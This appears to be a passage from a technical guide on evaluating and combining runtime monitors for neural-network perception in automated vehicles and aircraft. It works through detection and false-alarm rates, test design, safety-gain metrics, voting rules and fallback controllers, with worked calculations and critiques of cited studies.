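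Take 100,000 frames, of which 2% have a wrong output. A monitor with a detection rate of 80% and a false alarm rate of 5% produces these counts:

| | Output wrong | Output correct |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 1,600 | 4,900 |
| No alarm | 400 | 93,100 |

Precision is the share of alarms that are correct:

1,600 / (1,600 + 4,900) = 24.6%.

So three out of four alarms are false, although the monitor flags only one correct output in 20. Correct outputs are so much more common than errors that even this small share of them outnumbers the errors. At 30 frames per second, the 100,000 frames last just under 56 minutes, so the monitor raises about 5,300 false alarms an hour. Reducing the false alarm rate to 0.1% without losing any detections would raise precision to 94% but still leave about 106 false alarms an hour.

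Precision depends on how common errors are, as it did with the quantile monitor for memory faults. In the next table, the detection rate stays at 80% and the false alarm rate at 5%, and only the network's error rate changes.

| Share of outputs that are wrong | Precision |
|---|---|
| 50% | 94% |
| 20% | 80% |
| 2% | 25% |
| 0.1% | 1.6% |

Many published tests mix ordinary and altered images in roughly equal numbers, which puts them near the top of this table. To find the precision on the road, an engineer has to recalculate it from the test's detection and false alarm rates, using the error rate expected in driving.

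Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, is even less informative. The monitor in the example is right on 94.7% of frames, but a monitor that never raised an alarm would be right on 98%.

Most monitors produce a score, so their detection and false alarm rates depend on the threshold. Researchers often avoid choosing one by plotting the detection rate against the false alarm rate for every threshold and reporting the area under the curve. This area equals the probability that a randomly chosen wrong output scores higher than a randomly chosen correct one, so random scores give 0.5. If three wrong outputs score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and four correct ones score 0.8, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the wrong output scores higher in 10 of the 12 pairs, so the area is 0.83.

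A useful monitor and a useless one can have the same area under the ROC curve. Suppose monitor A gives half of the errors higher scores than any correct output, and its scores for the other half are no better than random. Monitor B gives its highest scores to a quarter of the correct outputs, and ranks every error just below them and above the remaining correct outputs. Both have an area of 0.75, but monitor A can catch half of the errors without a false alarm, whereas monitor B catches none until it has flagged 25% of the correct outputs.

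The detection rate at a fixed false alarm rate avoids this problem, provided the car could tolerate that false alarm rate. Papers usually fix it at 5%, whereas the requirements table allows only one false alarm in 100 hours for a missed person. Confirming alarms over several frames can make up part of the difference, but a ranking of monitors at 5% may not hold at such low rates.

### Building the tests

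No single kind of test measures everything an engineer needs to know.

| Test | What the engineer does | What it measures well | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault injection | Flips bits, freezes frames, delays boxes | Detection and delay, because the start of the fault is known | Real faults may occur in other places or proportions |
| Corrupted images | Adds blur, fog or noise to labelled frames | The fault strength at which detection begins | Artificial fog and dirt differ from real ones |
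| New classes | Leaves a class out of training, or adds images from another dataset | Response to objects the network cannot name | The other dataset may also differ in camera or place |
| Simulation | Runs the same scene with and without the monitor | Whether the alarm prevents a crash | Simulated images differ from real ones |
| Recorded drives | Runs the monitor on real footage and labels it afterwards | False alarm rate in ordinary traffic | Dangerous events are rare, and labelling is expensive |

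An injected fault does not always cause a wrong output. *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues, 2022) shows a simulated street in which the detector found the pedestrian through added smoke but missed them in added sun flare. An alarm in the smoke is a detection if the tester scores the monitor on finding faults, but a false alarm if the tester scores it on finding wrong outputs. The tester should record both the fault and the output for every test frame, so that they can calculate the rates either way later.

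Whether an alarm on a new class is justified depends on the network's task. An image classifier cannot correctly classify an object it has no label for, so every alarm on a new class is justified. But a pedestrian detector that reports no pedestrian in an image of a dog is correct, so an alarm on that image is a false alarm.

The choice of faults can also determine in advance which monitor does well. Dario and colleagues applied five corruptions at three strengths to 2,212 synthetic runway images, producing 33,180 altered images. The recorded position and attitude of the aircraft stayed the same, so their monitor for operating conditions could not detect the corruption. A fair comparison of all three monitor types also needs flights outside the permitted approach path, some of which were in the original test set.

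Tests on separate stored images tend to overestimate how well the whole vehicle will perform. Ferreira and colleagues cite a study by Haq and colleagues in which simulated driving revealed several safety violations that tests on stored images did not. In a simulator, a late or missing box changes where the car goes next and what the camera records, an effect that tests on stored images leave out. Comparing monitors on stored images takes few resources, so engineers can test many that way and then run the best ones in simulation.

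Measuring the false alarm rate still requires recorded drives, because neither simulation nor altered images contain the full variety of situations that trigger false alarms, such as car washes, costumes and steep hills. Ferreira and colleagues recommend repeating such evaluations periodically, since traffic and surroundings change.

### Why thresholds need separate data

If an engineer chooses the threshold that works best on the test faults and then reports results on those same faults, the results will overstate the monitor's performance. Testing on different images of the same faults does not fully solve the problem, because a kind of fault that nobody used for tuning may occur on the road.

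*Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* measures how much the images used to set a monitor's threshold matter. The researchers tested 24 combinations of dataset, image classifier and monitor against nine threats, including unknown classes, blur and deliberate manipulation. For each threat, they set the threshold using either familiar images alone or familiar images plus examples of the threat being tested, the other eight threats, or all nine. They always tuned and tested on different images.

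Thresholds worked best when the tuning data contained both familiar images and examples of the tested threat. The paper concludes that earlier results which assumed knowledge of the threat may not represent real use. Adding the eight other threats to the familiar images did not make up for leaving out the tested one. When each dataset was used with its better tuning method, familiar images alone did as well as this mixture or better, depending on the measure. The paper attributes this to unrelated threats spreading the scores so widely that no single threshold suits them all.

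The measure used for tuning matters too. A common choice is F1, which combines precision and detection rate:

F1 = 2 × precision × detection rate / (precision + detection rate).

In 116 of 864 experiments, maximising F1 produced a threshold that rejected every test image. This happens when the tuning data contains too many errors. If 80% of the outputs are wrong, a monitor that flags everything has a precision of 80%, a detection rate of 100% and an F1 of 0.89. The researchers got more useful thresholds by balancing the data or by maximising the geometric mean,

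√(detection rate × (1 − false alarm rate)),

which is zero for a monitor that flags everything. Balanced F1 produced more cautious monitors, and the geometric mean produced fewer false alarms. Neither measure includes the requirement of one false alarm in 100 hours, so for the pedestrian detector it is better to fix the tolerable false alarm rate first and accept whatever detection rate results.

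These experiments used small photographs and classifiers, so the size of the effect may differ for a pedestrian detector. But the precaution takes little effort. The engineer can set the threshold on ordinary labelled drives and keep entire kinds of fault, such as fog and dirt, out of the tuning data. If the hazard analysis includes a specific threat, examples of it belong in the tuning data, but the resulting detection rate then applies only to that threat.

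The engineer should split the data by whole drives or places, as with the calibration sets for input monitors. Dario and colleagues, for example, assigned each runway entirely to either training or validation.

### How many faults to inject

Suppose a monitor misses 1% of faults. The chance that it catches n faults in a row is 0.99ⁿ, and for 299 faults this is

0.99²⁹⁹ = 4.95%.

A monitor that detects fewer than 99% of faults has less than a 5% chance of catching all 299 faults in a test. An engineer whose monitor catches all 299 can therefore claim a detection rate of at least 99% with 95% confidence. The table gives the number of faults needed for each of the three coverage levels used in the standards.

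| Detection rate to show | No misses | One miss | Two misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 6 | 10 | 14 |
| 90% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 | 628 |

The engineer has to choose the number of faults before the test, because adding more after every miss until the result looks good overstates the detection rate.

The claim holds only for faults drawn in the same way as those tested. If all 299 faults are the same kind of blur, the test doesn't measure whether the monitor catches a frozen camera. Even a varied test can include no faults of a rare kind. If 1% of all faults belong to a kind that the monitor never catches, there is about a 5% chance that none of the 299 will be of that kind.

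The faults must also be independent. If the engineer freezes the camera once and the monitor raises an alarm on each of the next 299 frames, those alarms count as one test. The engineer should vary the scene, speed, lighting and starting moment for each fault.

Only dangerous faults count toward diagnostic coverage, and most random bit flips are harmless. If one flip in 100 is dangerous, the engineer needs about 29,900 injections to get 299 dangerous faults. Injecting faults only into critical bits is quicker, but the result then applies only to those bits and has to be weighted by how often each would fail in service.

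Estimates of the detection rate are also imprecise when they rest on a small number of natural errors. If a monitor catches 80 of 100 independent errors, the true detection rate could plausibly be between 71% and 87%. If the 100 errors all involve the same five pedestrians, the range is much wider.

As with late frames, the test for false alarms must last about three times as long as the permitted interval between them. A limit of one false alarm in 100 hours requires about 300 hours of representative driving with no false alarms, and the stricter limit for memory faults requires 3,000 hours.

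All these calculations concern faults that occur by chance, and an attacker who knows how a monitor works may be able to avoid it.

### Safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost

Detection and false alarm rates ignore how dangerous an error is. Guerin and colleagues introduced safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost to take the consequences into account. They first give each situation a safety score and a mission score, which measures progress with the journey. They then average three differences over the test cases:

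- Safety gain is the safety score with the monitor minus the score without it.
- Residual hazard is the safety score with a perfect network minus the score with the monitored one.
- Availability cost is the mission score without the monitor minus the score with it.

Safety gain and residual hazard add up to the hazard of the unmonitored network, so their sum should be the same for every monitor tested on the same data.

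In the simplest version, the safety score is 0 when the output is wrong and the monitor raises no alarm, and the mission score is 0 when the output is correct and the monitor raises one. Each score is 1 in all other cases. The monitor in the 100,000-frame example then has a safety gain of 0.016, a residual hazard of 0.004 and an availability cost of 0.049. Dario and colleagues divide the first two by the number of wrong outputs and the third by the number of correct outputs, instead of dividing all three by the number of frames, which gives 0.80, 0.20 and 0.05. Anyone comparing two papers has to check which denominators each uses.

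The measures are more useful when they reflect what happens to the car. Guerin and colleagues simulated a pedestrian stepping out between parked cars. A detector triggered the brakes, and a monitor also stopped the car if the image lost contrast or the detector's bounding boxes changed implausibly between frames. They ran the scene 53 times with twelve kinds of image fault, such as smoke, rain and missing blocks of pixels, and scored the monitor in two ways.

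| What the scores count | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector errors in each frame | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
| Collisions and time spent moving | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 |

The first row corresponds to a detection rate of 76% and a false alarm rate of 8.6%, but the monitor prevented only half of the accidents, apparently four of eight, and the car lost 80% of its driving time.

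The loss is large because an alarm stopped the car for the rest of the 220-frame run, so one false alarm in frame 40 eliminated 180 frames of driving. A gentler response would have reduced this loss. The simulated car also stopped instantly, and a real one with a braking distance might have avoided fewer accidents. The results in the second row therefore depend on both the monitor and its response, and an engineer who changes the response has to repeat the test.

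False alarms can also reduce safety directly. In another experiment, Guerin and colleagues tested a monitor that rejects landing sites for a drone in an emergency. Its safety gain was 0.805 when scored on the unsafe sites it rejected, but 0.108 when scored on where the drone finally landed. In some images the gain at landing was negative because the monitor had rejected a good site and left only worse ones. For the pedestrian detector, a monitor that withholds braking can also reduce safety, but a count of detector errors would record this only as lost availability.

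### How monitors compare

A monitor that raises alarms at random flags the same share of wrong and correct outputs, so its detection rate equals its false alarm rate. A useful monitor needs a detection rate higher than its false alarm rate, which some monitors do not achieve. Guerin and colleagues tested two monitors on a mixture of ordinary photographs and copies with altered brightness. The one that read the classifier's activations had a safety gain of 0.074, a residual hazard of 0.251 and an availability cost of 0.154. These figures correspond to a detection rate of 23% and a false alarm rate of 23%, which is no better than chance, though the three original figures do not make this obvious. The other monitor used an autoencoder and had a detection rate of 57% and a false alarm rate of 45%. The researchers chose simple monitors to illustrate their measures, so the results do not show how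 well activation monitors work in general.

A 2021 benchmark by Ferreira and others covered unknown classes, altered images and deliberate manipulation. According to a later survey by Ferreira and colleagues, most of the monitors designed to recognise unfamiliar inputs missed many cases and raised many false alarms when scored on the network's errors.

A more recent comparison applies the three safety measures to real street scenes. Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025), in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, built a monitor that predicts from the driving conditions whether an object detector will miss something. It uses the weather, the type of road, the time of day and image properties such as brightness and contrast. During training, it groups similar conditions and learns for each group whether the detector is reliable. The groups are fuzzy, so a scene can belong partly to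 a group. Membership is 1 for an image that matches the group's typical example and falls as the conditions differ more.

The result is a short list of readable rules. Training produced ten groups, and the detector was unreliable in two of them. One of the two contained dark, low-contrast images of city streets on clear nights. Engineers can use such rules to exclude conditions from the operational design domain, which is harder with a monitor that gives only a score.

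Salvi and colleagues compared the fuzzy monitor with three standard classifiers and a random classifier on images from BDD100K. They scored each monitor once on all missed objects and once on just the hazardous misses, in which the detector overlooked a stopped car ahead.

| Monitor | Safety gain, all misses | Availability cost, all misses | Safety gain, hazardous misses | Availability cost, hazardous misses |
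|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.202 | 0.236 | 0.0015 | 0.43 |
| Gaussian naive Bayes | 0.185 | 0.208 | 0.0022 | 0.39 |
| Decision tree | 0.193 | 0.206 | 0.0011 | 0.40 |
| Neural network | 0.033 | 0.050 | 0.0048 | 0.77 |
| Fuzzy monitor | 0.018 | 0.014 | 0 | 0.03 |

The fuzzy monitor has the lowest safety gain in both tests, although the paper's abstract claims that it improves safety more than other monitors. Its availability cost is low because it flagged only about 3% of the images. None of the flagged images contained a hazardous miss.

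Salvi and colleagues argue that the monitor could add little safety because they had already excluded the conditions in which the detector was unreliable. This does not fit the residual hazard of 0.40 for all misses, which means the detector overlooked something in about 40% of the images without an alarm from the monitor. The argument is more plausible for hazardous misses, since there were only about a dozen in some 2,300 images. With so few, a monitor that catches none could still have a true detection rate of over 20%.

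The comparison with the other monitors is also uncertain. Safety gain and residual hazard for all misses should add up to the same total in every row, but the totals range from 0.40 to 0.47, so the rows may not describe the same images. The random monitor's figures imply that it flagged 51% of the wrong outputs and 39% of the correct ones, a larger difference than chance would normally produce in a test of this size.

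The fuzzy monitor's figures imply that it detects about 4% of errors, with a false alarm rate of about 2.5%. This is slightly better than random alarms at the same frequency, which would catch about 3% of errors. The monitor's readable rules may help engineers decide where to allow the detector to operate, but on this evidence the monitor would add very little protection once the car is driving.

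## Combining monitors and responding to alarms

Every monitor described so far misses some kinds of fault entirely, and most raise too many false alarms to control the brakes alone. An engineer therefore has to decide which monitors to run together, how many must raise an alarm before the car reacts, and how it should react.

### Which monitor catches which fault

The matrix applies the results of the earlier sections to the pedestrian detector. "Yes" means a monitor catches most faults of that kind, "partly" means it catches some, and "no" means it provides no useful information about them. Frame checks test whether the image is intact, fresh and clear. Computer checks include timing, resource signals and the checksum of the weights.

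| Fault | Frame checks | Unfamiliar-input monitor | Activation monitor | Plausibility rules | Lidar or radar | Computer checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen or missing frame | Yes | No | No | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Dirt, fog or glare | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | No |
| Object of an unknown class | No | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | No |
| Missed person in an ordinary scene | No | No | Partly | Partly | Yes | No |
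| Non-existent person | No | No | Partly | Partly | Partly | No |
| Deliberate manipulation | No | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Damaged weight | No | No | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| Late boxes | Partly | No | No | No | Partly | Yes |

Three more input monitors would not help with the man in the grey jacket, because none of them would catch this case. A geometric lidar check would help, as long as he is within its range.

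Schotschneider and colleagues also conclude that no single monitor covers every risk. Their own, coarser matrix compares input, internal and output monitors on errors with familiar data, unfamiliar data and attacks. Internal monitors have the most ticks in every column, but the ticks are not detection rates, and the matrix has no column for hardware or timing faults.

### Requiring one alarm or several

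Suppose two monitors each detect 80% of wrong outputs and raise a false alarm on 5% of correct ones, independently of each other. If an alarm from either is enough, an error escapes only when both miss it:

1 − 0.2 × 0.2 = 96%.

Suppose two monitors each have a detection rate of 80% and a false alarm rate of 5%, and their errors are independent. If the car reacts when either monitor raises an alarm, the detection rate rises to 1 − 0.2 × 0.2 = 96%, but the false alarm rate also rises, to 1 − 0.95 × 0.95 = 9.75%. If the car reacts only when both raise an alarm, the detection rate falls to 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% and the false alarm rate to 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25%. With a third monitor of the same quality, the car could react when at least two raise an alarm.

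| Rule | Detection rate | False alarm rate | False alarms per hour at 30 frames per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| One monitor alone | 80% | 5% | 5,400 |
| Either of two | 96% | 9.75% | 10,530 |
| Both of two | 64% | 0.25% | 270 |
| Any two of three | 90% | 0.73% | 783 |

Two out of three is better than one monitor on both counts, but only because the calculation assumes independence. If two monitors miss exactly the same errors, the either-rule stays at 80%. More generally, if one monitor misses a share q of the errors that the other misses, the either-rule detects

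1 − 0.2 × q.

With q = 0.6, this is 88%, so the second monitor has halved the expected gain while adding its full computing time.

A both-rule works best when the two monitors catch the same errors but raise false alarms on different frames. Ideally, the pair would keep the 80% detection rate and reduce false alarms to 0.25%. If both monitors react to sun glare, their false alarms might coincide, leaving the false alarm rate near 5%. An engineer can measure the overlap in detections and in false alarms by running both monitors on the same labelled drives and counting how often they agree.

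The response to an alarm can depend on whether the other monitor also raises one. Suppose 2% of outputs are wrong, and each monitor raises an alarm on 80% of wrong outputs and 5% of correct ones. The odds of an error are 1 to 49 before either monitor reports. An alarm multiplies these odds by 0.80/0.05 = 16, and silence multiplies them by 0.20/0.95 = 0.21. If the monitors are independent, the probability of an error is about 84% when both raise an alarm and about 6% when only one does. The car could respond gently to a single alarm and firmly to two.

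### Confirming an alarm over time

With a false alarm rate of 5%, three false alarms in a row have a probability of

0.05³ = 0.0125%

if successive frames are independent. That is about 13 confirmed false alarms an hour instead of 5,400. If each false alarm has an 80% chance of repeating in the next frame, the probability is

0.05 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 3.2%.

The car would then have about 690 separate runs per hour of three or more false alarms. Confirmation would still remove isolated alarms, but not long runs caused by, say, a costume that stays in view.

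Confirmation also delays true alarms. A monitor that catches each faulty frame with 80% probability needs 1.25 frames on average to raise its first alarm, and 4.8 frames to raise three in a row. At 30 frames per second, the difference is almost 120 milliseconds.

A three-out-of-five rule tolerates gaps between flagged frames. If the frames are independent, the monitor detects a fault within five frames 94% of the time, compared with 72% for a rule that requires three in a row. However, a group of five correct frames has a 0.12% chance of triggering a false alarm, about nine times the chance for a group of three under the three-in-a-row rule. Waiting for five frames instead of three also adds 67 milliseconds, nearly all of the 70 milliseconds left in the time budget.

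Combining both methods, so that two independent monitors must agree in three successive frames, would give about one false alarm in 590 hours, which meets most of the limits in the requirements table. But given three successive faulty frames, both monitors would flag all three only 26% of the time. The 590-hour figure also assumes independence that video rarely has, so the engineer has to confirm it on recorded drives.

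### Four estimates for a taxiing aircraft

*Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) describes a system that selects among its monitors instead of counting votes. In this system, a neural network steers an aircraft along a taxiway or runway by estimating its distance from the centreline. Collins Aerospace developed the safety design with academic and industrial partners in Assured Autonomy, a research programme run by the US defence agency DARPA.

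Three monitors estimate the aircraft's distance from the centreline without the network:

- The GPS monitor adds up the measured velocity over time. It is the preferred source.
- The computer-vision monitor finds the painted line with conventional edge and pattern detection. The system uses it when GPS is missing or has the larger estimated error, and also to correct the GPS position.
- The inertial monitor adds up measured accelerations. It takes over when neither of the others is available, starting from their best recent estimate.

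The inertial monitor is suitable only for bridging short gaps, because an undetected acceleration error of 0.01 metres per second squared would shift its position estimate by half a metre after 10 seconds and by 18 metres after a minute.

A fourth monitor checks whether the camera image resembles the network's training data. The system uses this check to decide when the aircraft may resume normal taxiing after an intervention.

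The selector continually chooses the estimate with the highest confidence, and a contingency manager commands the aircraft to continue, slow down or halt. The command depends on both the aircraft's current position and where it would stop if it braked. Slowing down shortens the stopping distance and gives the network and the monitors time to improve their estimates, so the aircraft stops on the runway less often. The team generated the selector and the contingency manager from formal specifications, with a proof that the programs follow them.

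The team used badly trained networks to provoke errors. In one run, a network trained only on morning images steered at 4 p.m., and the monitor intervened to keep the aircraft safe. The demonstration consists of individual runs, so it gives no detection or false alarm rate.

Selection avoids the false alarms of an either-rule and the misses of a both-rule, but it relies on each monitor's estimate of its own error. If the GPS monitor reports an error of 1 metre when it is 8 metres off, the selector may choose it over a correct visual estimate. The design is also hard to apply to pedestrians, because no signal locates a person on a street the way GPS can locate an aircraft on a mapped runway. More generally, Cofer himself says it is uncertain whether engineers can always build monitors and backups that are simpler to verify than the network.

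*Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025) shows how to compare several measurements without a second sensor. It trains a network to locate features in the image and estimate the uncertainty of each location. It then adapts a check from GPS receivers, which use surplus satellites to test whether all the measurements fit one position. A feature that disagrees with the others by much more than its estimated uncertainty suggests an error. The check can fail if one cause, such as a tilted camera, shifts all the features consistently.

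### Lidar checks and motion checks together

*Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving A Lightweight Monitoring Approach* (Buerkle, Geissler and colleagues, 2021) combines two checks that miss different kinds of error. The lidar check divides a 100 by 100 metre area into cells, usually half a metre wide, and marks a cell as occupied if laser pulses hit an obstacle in it. An occupied cell outside every reported object suggests a missed object, and a reported object with no occupied cells suggests a false detection.

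The motion check uses two successive reports of an object to calculate its acceleration and turn rate and to predict its position. It raises an alarm if the acceleration exceeds 7 metres per second squared, the turn is impossibly fast, or the new position is too far from the prediction.

The researchers took perfect object lists from the CARLA simulator, injected errors and recorded which errors the checks found. The table shows roughly how large an error had to be for the checks to detect it reliably.

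| Injected error | Lidar check | Motion check |
|---|---|---|
| Constant shift in position | 0.7 m | Not detected |
| Brief jump in position | 0.7 m | 0.4 m |
| Constant error in speed | Not detected | 6 m/s |
| Brief error in speed | Not detected | 2 m/s |

A calculation explains the last two rows. If a person's reported speed jumps by 3 metres per second within 0.1 seconds, the implied acceleration is 30 metres per second squared, far above the limit. If the speed is wrong by 3 metres per second in every report, the acceleration looks normal, and the person's position differs from the prediction by only 0.3 metres per step, which measurement uncertainty can hide.

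Buerkle and colleagues regard position errors of 1 metre and speed errors of 3 metres per second as typically dangerous. Their monitor can detect errors of those sizes, except for constant speed errors, which it detects only from 6 metres per second. The lidar check works reliably only when an object is reported as too far away. They argue that an object reported as too close merely makes the car cautious, but in the running example this error could trigger ghost braking.

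The lidar check raised no false alarms until the added position noise exceeded about 0.3 metres, and the motion check's false-alarm rate stayed below 0.5%. At 30 updates per second, a rate of 0.5% would still produce 540 false alarms an hour for each tracked person. With real lidar data, the lidar check found about 90% of large position errors and missed the rest because other objects hid some of the targets.

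On a processor that could meet automotive safety requirements, the two checks took about 18 and 13 milliseconds on average. At those speeds they would just fit between frames even if run one after the other, but slower runs would take too long. All the errors were artificial, so the test does not measure how many of a real detector's mistakes the two checks together would catch.

### Learned combiners and different time scales

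Engineers can also train a model to combine the alarms. *Insufficiency-Driven DNN Error Detection in the Context of SOTIF* (Hacker and Seewig, 2023) does this in the traffic-sign system mentioned earlier, which uses saliency maps, confidence scores and perturbation checks. (SOTIF, "safety of the intended functionality", is the subject of ISO 21448.) According to Schotschneider and colleagues, a meta-model uses the results of these checks to predict whether conditions are likely to cause an error. Of the 16 methods in the survey's overview, only this one is listed as capturing all three of errors on familiar data, unfamiliar inputs and attacks.

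A learned combiner can account for overlap between monitors. If two monitors always react to the same glare, it can learn to count them almost as one. But it needs labelled examples of errors, and its weights may be wrong for kinds of error missing from those examples. A fixed two-out-of-three rule is less flexible but much easier to check.

*Towards Multi-timescale Online Monitoring of AI Models* (Kaakai and Raffi, 2023) instead combines checks over different periods. Present-time monitoring tests the current input or output against a limit. Near-past monitoring looks for patterns over several cycles, such as an output that oscillates. Near-future monitoring extends a trend to predict when a value will cross its limit. For the pedestrian detector, these could be a check for six-metre pedestrians, a count of gaps in a track over the last second, and a warning that fog will soon reduce contrast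 too far. If contrast is 30%, falls by one percentage point per second and must stay above 20%, the car has 10 seconds to prepare.

They include the past on the grounds that a well-designed system tolerates one wrong prediction, whereas an error that persists is more likely to coincide with another fault. This fits the earlier example of a tracker that bridges short gaps, but one wrong prediction could still be dangerous when someone steps out just ahead of the car.

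So far, only the present-time checks have results. They test images for brightness and blur before a network inspects welds on car axles. The French testing laboratory LNE evaluated them on 11,000 images:

| Image fault | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Vertical motion blur | 68% | 90% |
| Horizontal motion blur | 68% | 96% |
| Too dark | 79% | 99% |
| Too bright | 75% | 100% |

LNE counted an alarm as correct if the image was at least moderately degraded, whether or not the network misjudged the weld. Kaakai and Raffi say the false alarms need to be reduced. In a factory, a false alarm takes an inspector a few seconds to check, so these figures are more acceptable there than in a car.

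### The SAFEXPLAIN safety patterns

SAFEXPLAIN, a European research project, produced reusable designs, called safety patterns, for combining AI with conventional safety functions. According to CORDIS, these patterns are based on existing standards and adapted to the project's computing platform. The project's publications also cover "semantically diverse" double and triple redundancy. Identical copies of a network all repeat the trained model's errors, so the redundant copies are meant to differ.

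In July 2025, the SAFEXPLAIN project presented a demonstrator with interchangeable blocks for inference (running the network), supervision and diagnostics. insideHPC's *BSC's SAFEXPLAIN Project* (2025) describes a pattern in which AI influences a decision but does not make it alone. In the space version, a network identifies a satellite and estimates its position and orientation for docking, while the platform checks for sensor faults and drift. Other versions are for assisted braking and railways.

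In the running example, this pattern would let the detector start gentle braking but require radar agreement for hard braking, which limits the harm from a false detection. Handling a missed pedestrian requires a separate path that lets radar or lidar start braking without the detector. The announcement gives no detection or false alarm rates. The project planned complete demonstrators for September 2025.

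### Choosing a response

*Taming Silent Failures* (Yang and Wang, 2025) divides responses into three groups. A fail-safe response brings the system to a state of minimal risk, for example with a controlled stop. A fail-operational response switches to a backup that keeps the function running. A fail-degraded response continues with reduced performance, such as a lower speed and a longer following distance. Each can cause harm in the wrong situation.

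| Response | Suitable use | When it is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Discard a frame | Single damaged or late frame | The fault persists, or the frame is the first to show a person |
| Use a backup sensor | Broken camera | The backup has the same weakness, or cannot tell a person from a cone |
| Slow down | Fog, unfamiliar street | Fast traffic is close behind |
| Hand over to the driver | Slowly worsening conditions | A collision is seconds away, or the driver is not paying attention |
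| Stop | No reliable perception left | The car is on a motorway, in a tunnel or on a railway crossing |
| Switch to a simpler controller | Late or untrustworthy outputs | The simpler controller can no longer prevent the crash |

If the system discards 15 frames in a row, the car gets no new boxes for half a second, during which it travels 7 metres at 50 km/h. The system should therefore respond more strongly when the number of consecutive discarded frames reaches a limit.

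The cause of the alarm determines whether a backup can help. Ferreira and colleagues note that a backup can replace a defective sensor but does not solve the problem of people in unfamiliar clothes. If the object belongs to no known class, like the dog described earlier, they advise against any response that depends on a better prediction.

Slowing from 50 to 30 km/h reduces the braking distance from about 12 metres to 4, assuming hard braking at 8 metres per second squared. Handing control to the driver has no such immediate benefit, because a car at 50 km/h travels about 14 metres during the second or so that an attentive driver needs to react.

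The probability of an error and the harm from each response can guide the choice. If failing to brake is R times as harmful as braking needlessly, braking is worthwhile when the probability that it is needed exceeds

1 / (1 + R).

Suppose R is 10 for hard braking and 100 for gentle braking, which gives limits of about 9% and 1%. If the suspected error is a missed person in the path, the earlier 6% from one alarm and one silence is high enough for gentle braking but not for hard braking. The 84% from two alarms is high enough for both. Estimates of harm are uncertain, but every alarm threshold assumes some estimate, and writing it down makes the assumption explicit.

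Yang and Wang warn that needless hard braking on a clear motorway creates a new danger and erodes trust. They tested a monitor for a simulated pedestrian detector. Its rule was that a person within 30 metres must have a confidence score above 0.8 in at least 90% of frames. The monitor raised no false alarms in 100 ordinary runs and detected 29 of the 31 failures in 100 difficult runs. It missed two failures in which the detector confidently labelled the person as something else, such as a statue.

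The 94% detection rate is less impressive than it sounds, because the researchers defined a failure as breaking the same rule that the monitor checks. Even zero false alarms in 100 runs would be consistent with a true rate of false alarms in about 3% of runs.

### Switching to a simpler controller

The two lidar systems described earlier are modeled on the Simplex architecture, which has three parts: a high-performance controller that normally operates the system, a simpler and better understood backup controller, and a monitor that selects which one is in control. Nesti and colleagues explain that engineers first used the design to test new controllers safely on critical systems.

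The monitor has to switch to the simple controller while that controller can still recover the system. For a system such as a balancing pendulum, engineers can calculate a region of attraction, the set of states from which the simple controller is sure to restore balance. Reachability analysis calculates which states the system could reach next, but it can take too much computing power for a complex vehicle. For their rover, the researchers used a safety envelope, which can limit the rover's speed and how close it gets to obstacles.

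Suppose the pedestrian detector's fallback brakes at 3 metres per second squared. At 50 km/h, the car travels 3 metres before the brakes take effect and another 32 metres before it stops, so the monitor must switch to the fallback at least 35 metres before a person. If it switches at 25 metres, the car hits the person at about 28 km/h, whereas hard braking would have stopped it in 15 metres. Switching to a fallback that seems cautious can therefore cause a collision, so the fallback must be allowed to brake harder when a person is closer than 35 metres.

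The system also needs a rule for switching back from the fallback controller. If the monitor returns control as soon as its score drops below the alarm threshold, the car may alternate between braking and accelerating. Nesti and colleagues warn that alternating controllers can make a system unstable, even if each works well alone. One remedy is hysteresis, which uses different thresholds for switching to the fallback and switching back. For example, the car might switch to the fallback at a score of 0.8 but return only after the score has stayed below 0.5 for three seconds. Another remedy is to blend the two controllers' commands gradually.

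### Forecasting which errors will matter

Most errors need no response. *System Safety Monitoring of Learned Components Using Temporal Metric Forecasting* (Sharifi, Stocco and Briand, 2024) gives the example of a car that mistakes a horse-drawn carriage for a truck but still keeps a safe distance. An alarm about the wrong label would be correct but useless. Similarly, one of the failures in Yang and Wang's test was a three-frame drop in confidence for a person on the pavement, whom the detector never lost.

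Sharifi and colleagues therefore predict whether the whole system will break a safety requirement. They first express the requirement as a number. For a taxiing aircraft that must stay within 5 metres of the centreline, it is

y = |distance from centreline| − 5.

At 3 metres from the line, y is −2, and at 6 metres it is +1, which is a violation. A forecasting network receives recent values of y, the perception network's recent outputs, and conditions such as cloud cover and the angle of the sun. It predicts a range of values for each of the next few time steps, and the monitor bases its decision on the worst-case end of that range.

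For the pedestrian detector, y could be the distance the car needs to stop minus the distance to the person. Suppose the forecast for y is −4 metres with a standard deviation of 2 metres. Under a bell curve, the value exceeded only 1% of the time is

−4 + 2.33 × 2 = +0.7 metres,

so the monitor raises an alarm, although the car will probably stop in time. With a standard deviation of 1 metre, the same calculation gives −1.7, and the car can continue.

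The researchers tested four types of forecasting network on simulated taxiing and lane keeping. The Temporal Fusion Transformer, which combines fixed conditions with changing measurements, was the most accurate at predicting imminent violations. It worked best when it forecast only as far ahead as the system's minimum reaction time. A longer forecast leaves more time to respond but is more uncertain, so it would probably cause more false alarms or missed violations.

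The method does not need the perception network's training data or activations, but it needs an independent measurement of y. The taxiing aircraft can get its distance from the centreline by GPS. If the pedestrian detector misses someone, the car needs radar or lidar to measure the distance to that person. Without that measurement, the forecast will be for an empty road.

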